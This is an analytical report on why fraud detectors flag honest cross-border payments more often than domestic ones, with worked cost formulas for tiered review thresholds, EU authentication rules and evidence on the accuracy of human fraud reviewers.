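Even a perfectly calibrated model gives cross-border payments higher scores. Suppose the combination of a new device and a large amount is 100 times as common in fraudulent payments as in genuine ones. If one domestic payment in 2,000 is fraudulent, a domestic payment with both signs has about a 5% chance of being fraud. If one cross-border payment in 200 is fraudulent, a cross-border payment with both signs has about a 33% chance. A firm that flags payments with at least a 20% chance of fraud would flag only the cross-border one.

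The calculation requires an accurate fraud rate, and for many corridors the firm doesn't have one. Suppose it handles 400 payments a year from Portugal to Ghana, and two are fraudulent. The observed rate is 0.5%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.8%. One criminal with two stolen cards could make every honest customer in that corridor look risky for a year. A firm can reduce this problem by combining small corridors with similar larger ones, but then it has to decide which corridors are similar.

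The firm may also have less information about each cross-border payment. The PIE task force says that it is hard for anyone to get complete data about a payment that crosses two networks, and that privacy laws often prevent firms from sharing what they know. A bank might not be able to see how old the receiving account is, or whether it has received other suspicious payments. If past fraudulent payments often had missing data, a model can learn to treat missing data as a sign of fraud, even when the only cause is that the other country's banks don't supply that field.

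Data that does arrive may be in an unfamiliar format. One bank may hold a customer's name in Cyrillic and another in Latin letters, or an address may have no postcode. The task force reports that more than 5% of payments do not go through without manual work, citing incorrect account details and codes as causes. It also says that checks made before a payment is sent are still at an early stage in many countries and often produce false positives.

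Honest customers who travel or emigrate behave much like account thieves. Someone who moves from Manila to Milan may change her phone, phone number, address and internet connection within a week, then start sending money to accounts she has never paid before. A thief who had taken over her account would leave nearly the same traces. A model that uses a customer's history, as BBVA's new one did, might recognise a frequent traveller, but that history doesn't help on a first trip or in the first month abroad.

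Some rules use the country as a stand-in for risk. Wedge and colleagues describe early fraud systems that simply checked whether a payment was happening in a different country. The merchant described earlier, which blocked every card issued outside the United States, applied the same idea. Such a rule leaves out everything else the firm knows about the customer.

Finally, the firm may have few options other than refusing the payment. The foreign bank may not support step-up authentication, or may apply it inconsistently. Pausing a payment to investigate it can also be legally risky. According to the task force, Brazil and the UK are among the few jurisdictions whose laws provide for such pauses when a firm suspects fraud.

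### Sanctions and money-laundering checks are separate

International payments can be delayed for reasons other than suspected fraud. Banks also check the names of the parties against official sanctions lists and look for signs of money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime). The task force cites a 2024 Financial Stability Board report, which found that countries apply money-laundering rules differently and that this can make cross-border payments slower and more expensive.

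These checks serve different purposes. A fraud check is meant to establish whether the account holder really wants to make the payment and whether somebody has deceived her. If she confirms that she is paying her brother's rent, that often settles the question. Her confirmation doesn't settle a sanctions match, because the payment may be illegal even if she and her brother both want it. The bank may also be unable to tell her why it is holding the payment, since many countries' money-laundering laws forbid banks to "tip off" customers about a suspicion.

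The customer sees the same delay whatever the cause, so surveys and complaints can easily mix the causes together. A firm that wants to measure its fraud detector's false positive rate should record which check stopped each payment. Otherwise it might relax its fraud thresholds and find that most of the delays remain.

### An invented example: equal precision, unequal treatment

Suppose a firm handles 900,000 domestic payments, of which 0.05% are fraudulent, and 100,000 cross-border payments, of which 0.5% are fraudulent. Both rates are about ten times higher than the real ones, but the tenfold gap between them is close to what the European card figures imply by number of payments. The detector flags 80% of fraudulent payments in both groups, along with 0.3% of honest domestic payments and 3% of honest cross-border ones.

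| Invented results | Domestic | Cross-border |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Frauds | 450 | 500 |
| Frauds flagged | 360 | 400 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 2,699 | 2,985 |
| False positive rate | 0.3% | 3% |
| Precision | 11.8% | 11.8% |

About one in eight or nine flagged payments is fraudulent, whether domestic or cross-border. Yet an honest cross-border customer is ten times as likely as an honest domestic one to have a payment flagged. Cross-border payments make up a tenth of the traffic but 53% of the false positives.

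The firm can't fix this by asking for equal precision and equal false positive rates at once. Rearranging the formula for precision from the first section gives

*f* = *r* × [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *P*) / *P*],

where *f* is the false positive rate, *r* the recall, *p* the share of payments that are fraudulent and *P* the precision. If recall and precision are the same in both groups, the only part that differs is *p* / (1 − *p*), the odds that a payment is fraudulent. These odds are about ten times higher for the cross-border payments, so the false positive rate has to be about ten times higher too. The exceptions are a detector that makes no false positives at all and one that catches no fraud.

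Suppose the firm required equal false positive rates instead, with the same recall and the same total of 5,684 false positives. Both rates would be 0.57%. The detector would flag 5,118 genuine domestic payments and 566 genuine cross-border payments, and its precision would be 6.6% for domestic payments and 41% for cross-border payments. The formula allows this combination, but the firm may not be able to build a detector that achieves it. If the firm only raised the threshold for cross-border payments, which the next section discusses, recall for those payments would fall.

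Equal precision and equal false positive rates are both reasonable aims. Equal precision means that a reviewer who checks a flagged payment is as likely to find fraud in one group as in the other. If false positive rates are equal, honest customers are equally likely to have a payment flagged wherever they send their money. The second aim is closer to what most people mean by fair treatment, but a firm could achieve it by flagging more honest domestic payments, which would help nobody.

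The tenfold gap in false positive rates also doesn't prove that the firm over-flags cross-border payments. The firm over-flags if the fraud it prevents doesn't justify the flags, and equal precision suggests that the average flag is equally justified in both groups. But the lowest-scoring flags may be much less justified than the average. If the 1,000 lowest-scoring flagged cross-border payments contained only 20 frauds, the firm would be stopping 49 honest payments for each fraud among them. That may be far too many, even though the group's overall precision is 11.8%.

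Better information can help honest customers without letting more fraud through. If better data cut the cross-border false positive rate from 3% to 1% at the same recall, the firm would flag 1,990 fewer honest payments, and its precision on cross-border payments would rise to 29%. The two groups' false positive rates would still differ, but every cross-border customer would be better off.

### Migrants and small exporters

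The burden falls mostly on people who often make cross-border payments. At the example's false positive rates, a migrant who sends money to her parents every month has a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with 3.5% for somebody who makes 12 domestic payments. These figures assume that false alarms are independent from one payment to the next. In practice, the detector would probably flag some customers repeatedly and others not at all, so fewer people would get false alarms, but those people would get more of them.

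A refused payment can do more harm to a migrant sending money to her parents than to a tourist. The tourist can often use another card, but the migrant may have only one account, and her parents may need the money for rent on a fixed date. If she turns to an informal courier instead, she loses a bank's protection, and the detector's figures will show only a refused payment.

A small exporter has a similar problem. If a pottery studio takes 1,000 foreign orders a year, the example's detector would flag about 30 genuine ones, compared with three if the orders were domestic. Some of those customers will try again, and others will buy from a local competitor. A large retailer can hire specialists to find out why foreign payments fail, or process payments through a bank in the customer's own country, which Hay and Saywell recommend, but a studio with two employees probably can't do either.

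PYMNTS's *Cross-Border Sales and the Challenge of Failed Payments* (2024) argues that friction in cross-border payments severely affects US merchants' international sales. But the executives surveyed for the $81 billion estimate all worked for firms with annual revenues above $100 million, so their answers may not apply to small exporters. None of the studies above measured false declines among migrants separately. These consequences follow from the arithmetic and from how detectors work, but their size is unknown.

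### A refused payment never reveals what it was

Nobody disputes a payment that never went through, so a firm can't count how many of the payments it refused were genuine. Without that number, it can't calculate its false positive rate or its precision directly.

Visa says a 2026 report on online merchants shows that false positives are still rising while fraud falls. That may be true, but merchants have to infer most of their false positives from other evidence.

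If a customer tries again and succeeds, that suggests the refused payment was honest, but honest customers may give up and thieves may also retry. Complaints are another clue, though many people don't complain, and a migrant who speaks little of the local language may be less likely than most to do so. A firm can also ask for step-up authentication instead of refusing the payment. However, a customer may fail the check only because she lost her phone signal, or pass it while being the victim of a scam.

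The missing outcomes can also make over-flagging permanent. Suppose a firm refuses nearly every payment from one country after an attack. It then collects almost no examples of genuine payments from there, so the next version of its model is trained on little evidence that the country has become safer. The few confirmed outcomes may come mostly from frauds that slipped through, which would make the country look even riskier. The set of genuine payments used in a red-team exercise also has few examples from that country.

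### Releasing a few payments at random

The most direct solution is to approve a small random share of the payments that the detector would have refused, then wait to see which turn out to be fraudulent. The choice has to be random because if staff picked the payments that looked most innocent, they would learn little about the rest.

Suppose the firm in the example releases 5% of the 3,385 flagged cross-border payments it would otherwise refuse, or 169 payments. Once the dispute period ends, it finds that 20 were fraudulent and 149 were genuine. Each released payment represents 20 flagged ones, so the firm estimates that the full group contained 149 × 20 = 2,980 genuine payments, close to the true figure of 2,985. The 95% interval runs from about 2,790 to 3,120. This gives an estimated cross-border false positive rate of 3%, with an interval of roughly 2.8% to 3.1%.

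To learn this, the firm has to let the 20 frauds through. Fraudulent card payments in the euro area average around €100, according to the Cyprus Mail figures, so releasing 20 of them would cost about €2,000. Fraudulent credit transfers average €1,800, so releasing 20 would cost €36,000. The firm should cover these losses itself, since it approved payments it had reason to suspect. It should also set a maximum amount, so that the experiment doesn't send somebody's life savings to a scammer.

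A firm will usually want to release fewer of the most suspicious payments. It can do this if it records each payment's chance of release and weights the results accordingly. A payment with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten, and one with a one-in-50 chance counts as 50. In symbols, the estimated number of genuine payments is

Σ *g*<sub>i</sub> / *q*<sub>i</sub>,

where the sum covers the released payments, *g*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if payment *i* was genuine and 0 if it was fraudulent, and *q*<sub>i</sub> is its chance of release.

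Suppose 2,400 of the flagged payments have moderately high scores and 985 have very high scores. The firm releases one in 10 of the first group and one in 50 of the second.

| Invented results | Released | Genuine | Weight | Estimated genuine payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately high scores | 240 | 228 | 10 | 2,280 |
| Very high scores | 20 | 14 | 50 | 700 |
| Total | 260 | 242 | | 2,980 |

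Without the weights, the firm would conclude that 93% of its refusals were mistakes, because 242 of the 260 released payments were genuine. With the weights, the estimate is 88%, which matches the true share. The weights also make the estimate more sensitive to chance. One more fraud among the 20 payments with very high scores would lower the estimated number of mistaken refusals by 50, so the firm would want to release more payments with such scores if it could afford the losses.

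This method provides no information about payments that have no chance of release. A firm can't release a payment that matches a sanctions list, and it shouldn't release one from a card reported stolen. The firm will also count a few fraudulent payments as genuine, because some victims never report the fraud.

The method is slow for small corridors. If the firm flags 12 payments a year between Portugal and Ghana and releases one in ten, it will see about one outcome a year. It would have to release many more of those payments, or combine the corridor with others, to tell whether that corridor's customers get too many false alarms.

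### Would sharing data between banks help?

Banks could also reduce false alarms by sharing more information about a payment before it goes through. Swift, the network many banks use to send international payment messages, tested two ways of doing this with 13 banks (Swift, 2025). Both used privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations compute results from each other's data without seeing that data. In the first test, banks checked with each other whether an account was suspicious.

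The second test used federated learning, which lets a model learn from frauds at all the participating banks without the banks sharing customers' records. Each bank trains a copy of the model on its own payments and sends a coordinator what the copy has learned, usually as changes to its internal numbers. The coordinator combines these changes into one model and sends it back to the banks, and the process repeats.

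The trial used ten million artificial transactions. Swift says the shared model was "twice as effective" at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one bank's data, but it doesn't define the phrase or give false positive rates in its announcement. Doubling recall at the same false positive rate would be a large improvement, but if the shared model also flagged three times as many genuine payments, honest cross-border customers would be worse off.

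Artificial data can show that the technology works and that banks can run it together, but not how common fraud is in a real corridor, because the designers choose that number. Unless they deliberately included misspelled names, missing addresses and migrants with new phones, the data lacks the honest payments that cause the most trouble. The designers also decide how much the simulated fraud spreads across banks. If each simulated criminal uses accounts at several banks, a shared model will almost automatically beat a single bank's model.

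The PIE task force describes a UK pilot that is more informative about false alarms. Pay.UK, which runs Britain's main systems for bank transfers, worked with three technology suppliers to analyse billions of real past payments over 12 months. On average, fraud detection improved by 40% at a "5:1 false positive rate", which normally means five false alarms for each fraud caught, or a precision of about 17%. But the payments were domestic, so the banks didn't face different privacy laws, foreign data formats or corridors with few payments.

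Swift said in September 2025 that it planned a second phase with real transactions. To find out whether sharing data helps honest customers, the banks would need to compare the two models' false positive rates at the same recall, separately for each group of corridors. Past data alone wouldn't be enough, because the banks wouldn't know whether the payments they had refused were fraudulent.

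## How should tiered thresholds be set?

A firm that can't get better data about a payment can still choose how to respond to the payment's fraud score. With a single threshold, the firm can only approve or refuse the payment, even when it is very unsure. Tiered thresholds add a middle group of payments that the firm checks further before it decides. The right limits for that group depend on the cost of the checks and the cost of mistakes.

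### Deriving the thresholds from costs

Suppose the further check is a human review. The calculation needs six quantities, two of which reuse letters that had other meanings in earlier formulas:

- *p*, the probability that the payment is fraudulent
- *A*, the loss if the firm approves a fraud
- *c*, the cost of refusing a genuine payment, including lost profit and goodwill
- *r*, the cost of a review
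- *s*, the share of reviewed frauds that the reviewers catch
- *f*, the share of reviewed genuine payments that they wrongly refuse

The next section discusses how to measure *s* and *f*. Averaged over many payments with the same *p*, each choice costs:

- approval: *pA*
- refusal: (1 − *p*)*c*
- review: *r* + *p*(1 − *s*)*A* + (1 − *p*)*fc*

The firm pays *r* for every review. It also loses *A* on the frauds that reviewers miss and *c* on the genuine payments that they refuse. Review becomes cheaper than approval when *p* rises above

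*p*<sub>1</sub> = (*r* + *fc*) / (*sA* + *fc*),

and refusal becomes cheaper than review when *p* rises above

*p*<sub>2</sub> = (*c*(1 − *f*) − *r*) / ((1 − *s*)*A* + *c*(1 − *f*)).

In an invented example, an approved fraud costs €400, a false decline €40 and a review €4. Reviewers catch 80% of frauds and wrongly refuse 5% of genuine payments. Review then has the lowest expected cost when the probability of fraud is between *p*<sub>1</sub> = 6/322, or about 1.9%, and *p*<sub>2</sub> = 34/118, or about 29%. Without reviewers, the firm would use a single threshold of *c*/(*A* + *c*) = 40/440, or about 9.1%.

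| Probability of fraud | Cost of approval | Cost of review | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **€2.00** | €6.39 | €39.80 |
| 5% | €20.00 | **€9.90** | €38.00 |
| 20% | €80.00 | **€21.60** | €32.00 |
| 50% | €200.00 | €45.00 | **€20.00** |

The middle tier vanishes if reviews are too expensive or too inaccurate. Review is worthwhile for some payments only if

*r* < (*s* − *f*) × *Ac* / (*A* + *c*).

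In the example, the limit is €27.27. If reviewers refuse genuine payments at the same rate as they catch frauds (*s* = *f*), no review is worth paying for, because the firm could do as well by refusing payments at random.

The limit on review cost can be very low for a card issuer. In the BBVA study described earlier, a false positive cost the bank about €1.10 on average and a missed fraud about €26. With reviewers as accurate as those in the example, a review would have to cost less than about 79 cents to be worthwhile. The bank would have more reason to pay for reviews if it also counted the merchant's lost sale and the customer's trouble.

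The middle tier is based on an idea from C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters. He showed in papers published in 1957 and 1970 that a machine should not name a character when its best guess is too likely to be wrong. Researchers call this the reject option, although "reject" here means passing the case to someone else. The single threshold comes from cost-sensitive learning, a branch of machine learning that assigns different costs to different mistakes. Charles Elkan set out its general form in 2001.

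The next table applies both systems to an invented million payments, with 1,000 frauds among them.

| Probability of fraud | Payments | Frauds | Single threshold | Tiered thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.9% | 992,000 | 220 | Approve | Approve |
| 1.9% to 9.1% | 6,000 | 240 | Approve | Review |
| 9.1% to 29% | 1,500 | 240 | Refuse | Review |
| Above 29% | 500 | 300 | Refuse | Refuse |

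With the single threshold, the firm stops 540 frauds and refuses 1,460 genuine payments, at a total cost of €242,400. With the tiers, it stops 684 frauds and refuses 551 genuine payments. The total cost falls to €178,440, including €30,000 for the reviews.

However, the false positive rate rises from 0.15% to 0.72%, because the detector now flags 7,220 genuine payments. Most of the affected customers only have to wait for a reviewer.

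### Tiers that payment firms use

Bambora, a payment processor, lets merchants set one risk score for a warning and another for a refusal. Its *risk thresholds* page reports that 90% of orders score below 5, 5% score from 5 to 10, 3% from 10 to 30, and 2% score 30 or more. A merchant who chose 5 and 30 would therefore get warnings on 8% of orders and refuse 2%. These shares help a merchant see how many orders each threshold would affect, but not how many of those orders are fraudulent.

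According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, the company is phasing out the default block at a score of 75 described in the first section. Merchants on suitable plans can instead choose among three settings, from "maximize protection" to "maximize revenue", and Stripe sets the thresholds with separate models. Before changing the setting, a merchant sees an estimate of how the change would affect fraud and accepted payments, based on its last four months of data.

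The payment company Airwallex sorts payments into allow, challenge and block, with different rules for businesses such as travel and digital goods. It says its false declines fell by around half in 2025, to about 1.4%, but it doesn't explain how it worked out which refused payments were genuine. It also credits better models for the drop, so it is unclear how much the challenge tier helped.

### Making the scores match real probabilities

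The formulas work only if the scores are calibrated, which means, for example, that about one in 20 payments with a score of 5% is fraudulent. A model can rank payments well without being calibrated.

Vendors don't always make clear whether a fraud score is a probability. Stripe calls its classic risk score the probability of a fraudulent dispute or an early fraud warning from the issuer, but its *Fraud scores explained* describes fraud scores in general as measures of relative risk. If a score of 75 meant a 75% chance of fraud, a single threshold at 75 would suit a merchant that lost three times as much from a false decline as from a fraud. Few merchants are likely to be in that position, so a merchant should check the scores against its own fraud outcomes before using them in a cost formula.

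Calibration often fails because of how firms train their models. Many discard most of the genuine payments so that fraud isn't so rare in the training data, and the model then overestimates the chance of fraud. If the firm kept a random share *b* of genuine payments and all the frauds, it can correct a score *q* with

*p* = *bq* / (*bq* + 1 − *q*).

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the firm trains its model on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, which means keeping only about 0.1% of the genuine ones. A score of 90% then corresponds to a real fraud probability of about 0.9%, so the firm in the example should approve the payment despite the high score.

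The firm can check the result by grouping past payments by score and comparing each group's average score with its actual share of fraud. It needs about 750 payments with known outcomes to measure a 2% fraud rate to within one percentage point. The firm should check different amounts and corridors separately, because errors can cancel out. A group with an average score of 2% might contain domestic payments with a 1% fraud rate and cross-border payments with a 5% rate. The firm has no outcomes to compare above the refusal threshold unless it releases some of those payments at random, as the previous section described.

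### Adjusting for the amount

Large frauds cost more, so *A* usually rises with the size of the payment. The effect on *c* is less clear. It might stay fixed, if a refused customer leaves for good whatever the amount, or it might rise with the payment, if the main cost is the lost profit on that one sale. The table compares a fixed *c* of €40 with a *c* of 10% of the loss, keeping the other values from the example.

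| Loss if the firm approves a fraud | *c* is €40: review from | Refuse from | *c* is 10% of the loss: review from | Refuse from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | 33% | 81% | No review | 9.1% |
| €100 | 7.3% | 59% | 5.6% | 19% |
| €400 | 1.9% | 29% | 1.9% | 29% |
| €2,000 | 0.4% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 32% |

Whether *c* is fixed or proportional to the amount, the firm should review large payments at lower fraud probabilities than small ones. But the refusal threshold falls with the amount if *c* is fixed and rises if *c* is proportional. A firm that refuses large payments more readily is assuming that losing an honest customer with a large order costs no more than losing one with a small order.

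The loss can also be much larger than the payment. Criminals make tiny purchases to test whether a stolen card works, so approving a €1 payment can lead to a €1,000 fraud the next day. One of Stripe's example rules automatically allows payments under $5. Such a rule would save honest customers trouble, but it could approve these card tests.

### When reviewers run out of time

Under these thresholds, reviewers receive 7,500 of the million invented payments. If they can't handle that many, the firm can raise *r*, treating their time as more expensive, until the queue is short enough. Adding €10 to *r* narrows the middle tier from 1.9–29% to about 5–20%.

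This method gives priority to payments near the single threshold of 9.1%, where approval and refusal cost the same and the firm is least sure what to do. Payments with the highest scores need review least, because the firm can refuse them straight away. The investigators in Dal Pozzolo's studies started with the highest scores, which is sensible for finding stolen cards to block but a poor way to decide which doubtful payments to approve.

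The firm also needs a plan for when no reviewer is free. The cheapest option is to use the single threshold temporarily, approving payments scored below 9.1% and refusing the rest. Leaving payments in a queue could cost more, especially if customers give up waiting.

### Step-up authentication as another tier

The same formulas work for step-up authentication, with different values. Suppose a passcode check costs €0.20, stops 90% of payments made with stolen cards, and loses 10% of honest customers because they fail it or give up. With *A* and *c* unchanged, the firm should challenge payments once the probability of fraud reaches about 1.2% and refuse them once it reaches about 47%. The check costs less than human review at every probability, so the firm wouldn't need reviewers for this kind of fraud.

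The result is very different for authorised push payment fraud, in which the deceived customer enters the passcode herself. If the check stops only 5% of these frauds but still loses 10% of honest customers, *s* is smaller than *f*, so the firm shouldn't use it even if it is free. Assuming reviewers catch 80% of both kinds of fraud, human review becomes the cheaper choice for a payment with a 5% chance of fraud once deception accounts for more than about 23% of frauds. A firm would therefore do better to score stolen credentials and deception separately than to use one overall score.

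Stripe's adaptive 3D Secure sends medium-risk payments for authentication. The customer usually doesn't have to do anything, because the issuer asks for proof of identity only if it notices something unusual. This keeps *f* low. Liability usually passes to the issuer, which also lowers the merchant's *A*. A merchant may therefore be happy to send through a payment that the issuer would rather refuse.

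One of Stripe's example rules requests 3D Secure authentication for payments above $25 with an elevated or high risk level. Some cards and wallets don't support 3D Secure, and payments that can't be authenticated still go through unless a second rule stops them. Blocking them all would turn away honest customers, so Stripe also shows how to send some of them to human review.

### EU limits on skipping authentication

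Payment firms in the EU can't choose the lower edge of the authentication tier freely. They must use strong customer authentication for most electronic payments unless an exemption applies. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) exempts low-risk remote payments if the firm's fraud rate is low enough. The lower the rate, the larger the payments that the firm may exempt:

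| Largest payment exempted | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The British version of the rules, *Exemptions from strong customer authentication*, defines this rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. The fraud total includes money the firm later recovers. The EBA has confirmed that the rate covers authenticated payments as well as exempted ones. According to another EBA answer, only the firm that applies the exemption has to meet the limit, so a merchant's processor doesn't need to know the issuer's fraud rate.

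Suppose a processor handles €100 million of remote card payments in 90 days. It can exempt payments of up to €250 if its fraud losses are at most €60,000, and up to €500 if they are at most €10,000. If it exempts too many risky payments, the resulting fraud can make it lose the exemption.

The firm must also check each payment in real time, and it can't use the exemption if it finds abnormal spending, unusual device information, malware, a known fraud scenario, an abnormal location for the payer or a high-risk location for the payee. An honest traveller may therefore have to authenticate a small purchase even if its fraud score is low. An auditor must check the firm's method, model and reported fraud rates at least once a year.

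These limits were still in force in early December 2026, but the EU is replacing the law behind them with a new Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament's final vote was expected from 14 December, and most of the rules will apply about 21 months after the regulation enters into force, according to a Greek news article, *Μετρητά χωρίς ΑΤΜ και επιστροφή χρημάτων στα θύματα τραπεζικής απάτης* (Dnews, 2026). The EBA will have a year from the regulation's entry into force to draft new standards, including those for exemptions, according to Vixio's *Revised EU Payments Regulation Package Moves Closer With Release of Draft Texts*. Those standards could change the fraud-rate limits.

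The new regulation would also affect the refusal threshold. A compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) would require a bank to suspend a payment if it had "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud. The fact that a payment is unusual would not be enough by itself, so a bank could not rely only on an anomaly detector. For most suspended payments, the bank would have to try to contact the payer. It could decide on an instant transfer without contacting the payer, but would have to give notice of a refusal within ten seconds.

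If the bank had such reasons and still let the payment through, the payer would bear none of the loss unless she had acted fraudulently. That could greatly change the bank's costs, because customers bore around 85% of losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024. A bank that counted only its own 15% of a €400 loss would set *A* at €60, which gives a single threshold of 40%. If it bore the full €400, the threshold would be 9.1%.

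### Separate thresholds for each corridor

If scores are calibrated within every corridor and mistakes are equally harmful in all of them, the firm should use the same thresholds everywhere, because *p* already reflects the corridor's risk. Honest customers in riskier corridors would still have more payments flagged.

Different costs can justify different thresholds. Suppose refusing a migrant's payment to her parents does twice as much harm as refusing an ordinary payment, so *c* is €80 instead of €40. The firm should then review her payments from 2.5% and refuse them from 46%. Other differences favour stricter thresholds. Money sent abroad may be harder to recover, which raises *A*, and reviewers who can't speak to the customer in her own language may make more mistakes.

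A firm may also find that it has been too strict in one corridor. In the previous section's invented example, the 1,000 lowest-scoring flagged cross-border payments might contain only 20 frauds. If the firm had been refusing all the flagged payments, it could raise the threshold and let those 1,000 through. The false positive rate would fall from 3% to 2%, while recall would fall from 80% to 76%. At €40 per false decline and €400 per missed fraud, the firm would save €39,200 and lose €8,000.

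That calculation assumes that fraudsters don't react. If they notice that the corridor has become easier to exploit, they may send more fraud through it, and 78 extra successful frauds would cancel the €31,200 gain. Nobody knows how many fraudsters would move to it, and a trial on a small share of payments may not reveal this, because criminals have little reason to change their habits until the lenient threshold applies to most payments.

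To match the domestic false positive rate of 0.3%, the firm would have to release about 2,700 of the genuine cross-border payments it flags, and probably many of the flagged frauds too. Unless the costs differ, this is an expensive way to make the rates equal.

Separate thresholds also treat customers with the same estimated risk differently. With the values above, if a payment had a 35% chance of fraud, the firm would refuse it from an ordinary customer but review it from a migrant. The firm might argue that refusal does more harm to migrants, but refused customers might disagree. The law can limit differences in the other direction. Stripe warns that the EU's Geo-blocking Regulation prohibits some blocking of payments from customers in member states.

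If a corridor really is risky, the firm can ask for more proof before it refuses anyone. In one Stripe example, a merchant requests 3D Secure for every card issued in listed countries. Honest customers there face an extra step, but most can still pay. The example also blocks many cards that don't support 3D Secure, but a merchant could send those payments to reviewers instead.

### How fraudsters exploit a fixed boundary

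A fraudster who knows that a firm checks every payment above €500 can stay just below that amount. If he doesn't know the threshold, he may be able to infer it from which payments pass. Tiers can give him more information than a single threshold, because a challenge suggests that the payment was suspicious but not enough to refuse.

Thresholds that depend on the amount also give fraudsters a reason to split payments. With a fixed *c* of €40, the firm in the earlier table reviews a €2,000 payment if the chance of fraud is at least 0.4%, but a €100 payment only if the chance is at least 7.3%. Twenty payments of €100 could therefore avoid the review that one payment of €2,000 would get. To prevent this, the firm can base *A* on the total the account might lose over a day or a week.

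A cumulative limit is a simpler version of the same idea. EU rules let firms skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30, as long as earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50 per payment and either €150 in total or five payments in a row. These limits stop a thief with one stolen card from making small payments indefinitely without authentication.

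These limits are much less useful against someone with hundreds of cards, who can use each one briefly. They also don't stop a customer who has been tricked into paying, since she can authenticate every payment. The firm can also add up payments by receiving account or device to help catch both. But a landlord or a popular shop also receives money from many people, so the firm should check a high total before refusing payments.

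Random checks make it risky for fraudsters to keep their payments just below a known review threshold. If a firm checks 5% of low-scoring payments at random, a fraudster who makes 20 of them has a 64% chance of being checked at least once. The fraudster might still pass the check, and honest customers would face many checks too. Reviewing 5% of the 992,000 low-scoring payments in the invented example would cost €198,400, more than the total cost of fraud, mistakes and reviews under the tiered system.

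Random checks are much cheaper when they are concentrated just below the review threshold. At a 1.5% chance of fraud, a review costs only €1.17 more than approval, compared with €5.68 more at 0.1%. The firm could review a small share of payments with a 1% chance of fraud, a larger share at 1.5% and all of them from 1.9%, so that attackers have no sharp threshold to find.

The firm can also change its thresholds during an attack. Stripe's dynamic thresholds block more elevated-risk and high-risk payments when its models detect an attack on a merchant, then return to normal. This avoids leaving emergency rules in place by mistake, but honest customers with unusual orders are more likely to be refused while the stricter thresholds apply.

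If each attempt gets a new draw, a fraudster can get past a random check by retrying until he avoids it. Stripe lets merchants apply a rule to a random percentage of matching payments, and gives every retry of the same payment the same outcome as the first attempt. A firm that runs its own random checks should also keep the outcome the same across retries, and treat attempts that differ only slightly as retries.

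## What do human reviewers add, and what does parallel review mean?

The cost formula in the previous section used hypothetical reviewers who caught 80% of the frauds they saw and wrongly refused 5% of genuine payments. In an experiment with real payments, professional analysts caught only about half of the frauds and refused 12% of the genuine payments. A firm whose reviewers perform like these analysts should send fewer payments to review. However skilled they are, reviewers who see only flagged payments can't catch fraud that the detector approved.

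### From the queue to a label

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the review process at a large online retailer. The retailer's model scored each payment from 0 to 1,000. Software approved payments that scored below 500, about 82% of the total, and refused those above 617, about 3%. People reviewed the payments in between, plus some others that the retailer's own rules had picked out. About 15% of the payments in the middle band were fraudulent.

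The reviewer sees the billing and delivery addresses, the items in the order, the location of the IP address, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. She can approve the payment, refuse it or pass it to a senior analyst, who does more research or contacts the customer. This second review is more reliable but takes much longer.

The firm can then use the reviewer's decision as a label to train the model, but that decision isn't proof of fraud. In the experiment, reviewers who could see the fraud score had a precision of 42%. Out of 1,000 reviewed payments, they would refuse about 74 frauds and 102 genuine payments. If the firm labelled every refusal as fraud, 58% of those labels would be wrong. The firm should therefore store the reviewer's verdict separately, and treat a payment as confirmed fraud only when the cardholder or the issuer confirms it. Mistaken approvals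 are easier to correct, because victims dispute many of them later.

### How accurate are reviewers?

Three professional analysts took part in the 2022 experiment. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version with the same analysts at the same retailer. Both teams used past payments with known outcomes, and they first hid the model's score from the analysts and then showed it.

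| | 2021, score hidden | 2021, score shown | 2022, score hidden | 2022, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments reviewed | 200 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Share that were fraudulent | 50% | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 51% | 77% | 82% |
| Frauds caught | 36% | 25% | 49% | 49% |
| Genuine payments refused | 16% | 20% | 19% | 12% |
| Average time per payment | 60 seconds | 45 seconds | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |

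The 2022 results are more realistic because the payments had the retailer's actual fraud rate. The accuracy of 82% was lower than the 85% that anyone would have scored by approving every payment.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the share of possible revenue, including customers' expected future purchases, that the retailer would lose through wrong decisions. They counted approving a fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value and refusing a genuine payment as a loss of 0.8 times its value. The analysts lost 9.5% of possible revenue without the score and 8.9% with it. If fraudulent and genuine payments had the same average value, approving everything would have lost about 13% and refusing everything 20%. So the analysts probably saved the retailer money. But the experiment didn't test how well the model would have done if it had been used alone to decide every payment,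 with one threshold within the band.

These results also change the invented cost example from the previous section, in which an approved fraud costs €400, a false decline €40 and a review €4. If reviewers catch 49.3% of frauds and refuse 12% of genuine payments, the firm should review payments with a fraud probability between about 4.4% and 13%, instead of between 1.9% and 29%. The most it should pay for any review falls from about €27 to €14.

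A firm that ignored these limits could lose money by adding reviewers. The invented detector from the first section flags 5,795 payments, of which 800 are fraudulent. Refusing them all would stop 800 frauds and turn away 4,995 honest customers. If reviewers this accurate judged the payments first, they would refuse only about 600 honest customers, but they would let through about 406 of the frauds. The firm would save roughly €176,000 on false declines, lose €162,000 to fraud and pay €23,000 for the reviews, leaving it about €10,000 worse off.

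A different firm's reviewers might do better or worse. The experiment had only about 75 frauds in each condition, so the 95% Wilson interval for the share caught runs from roughly 38% to 60%. The analysts also judged only payments the model was unsure about, which are probably harder than average.

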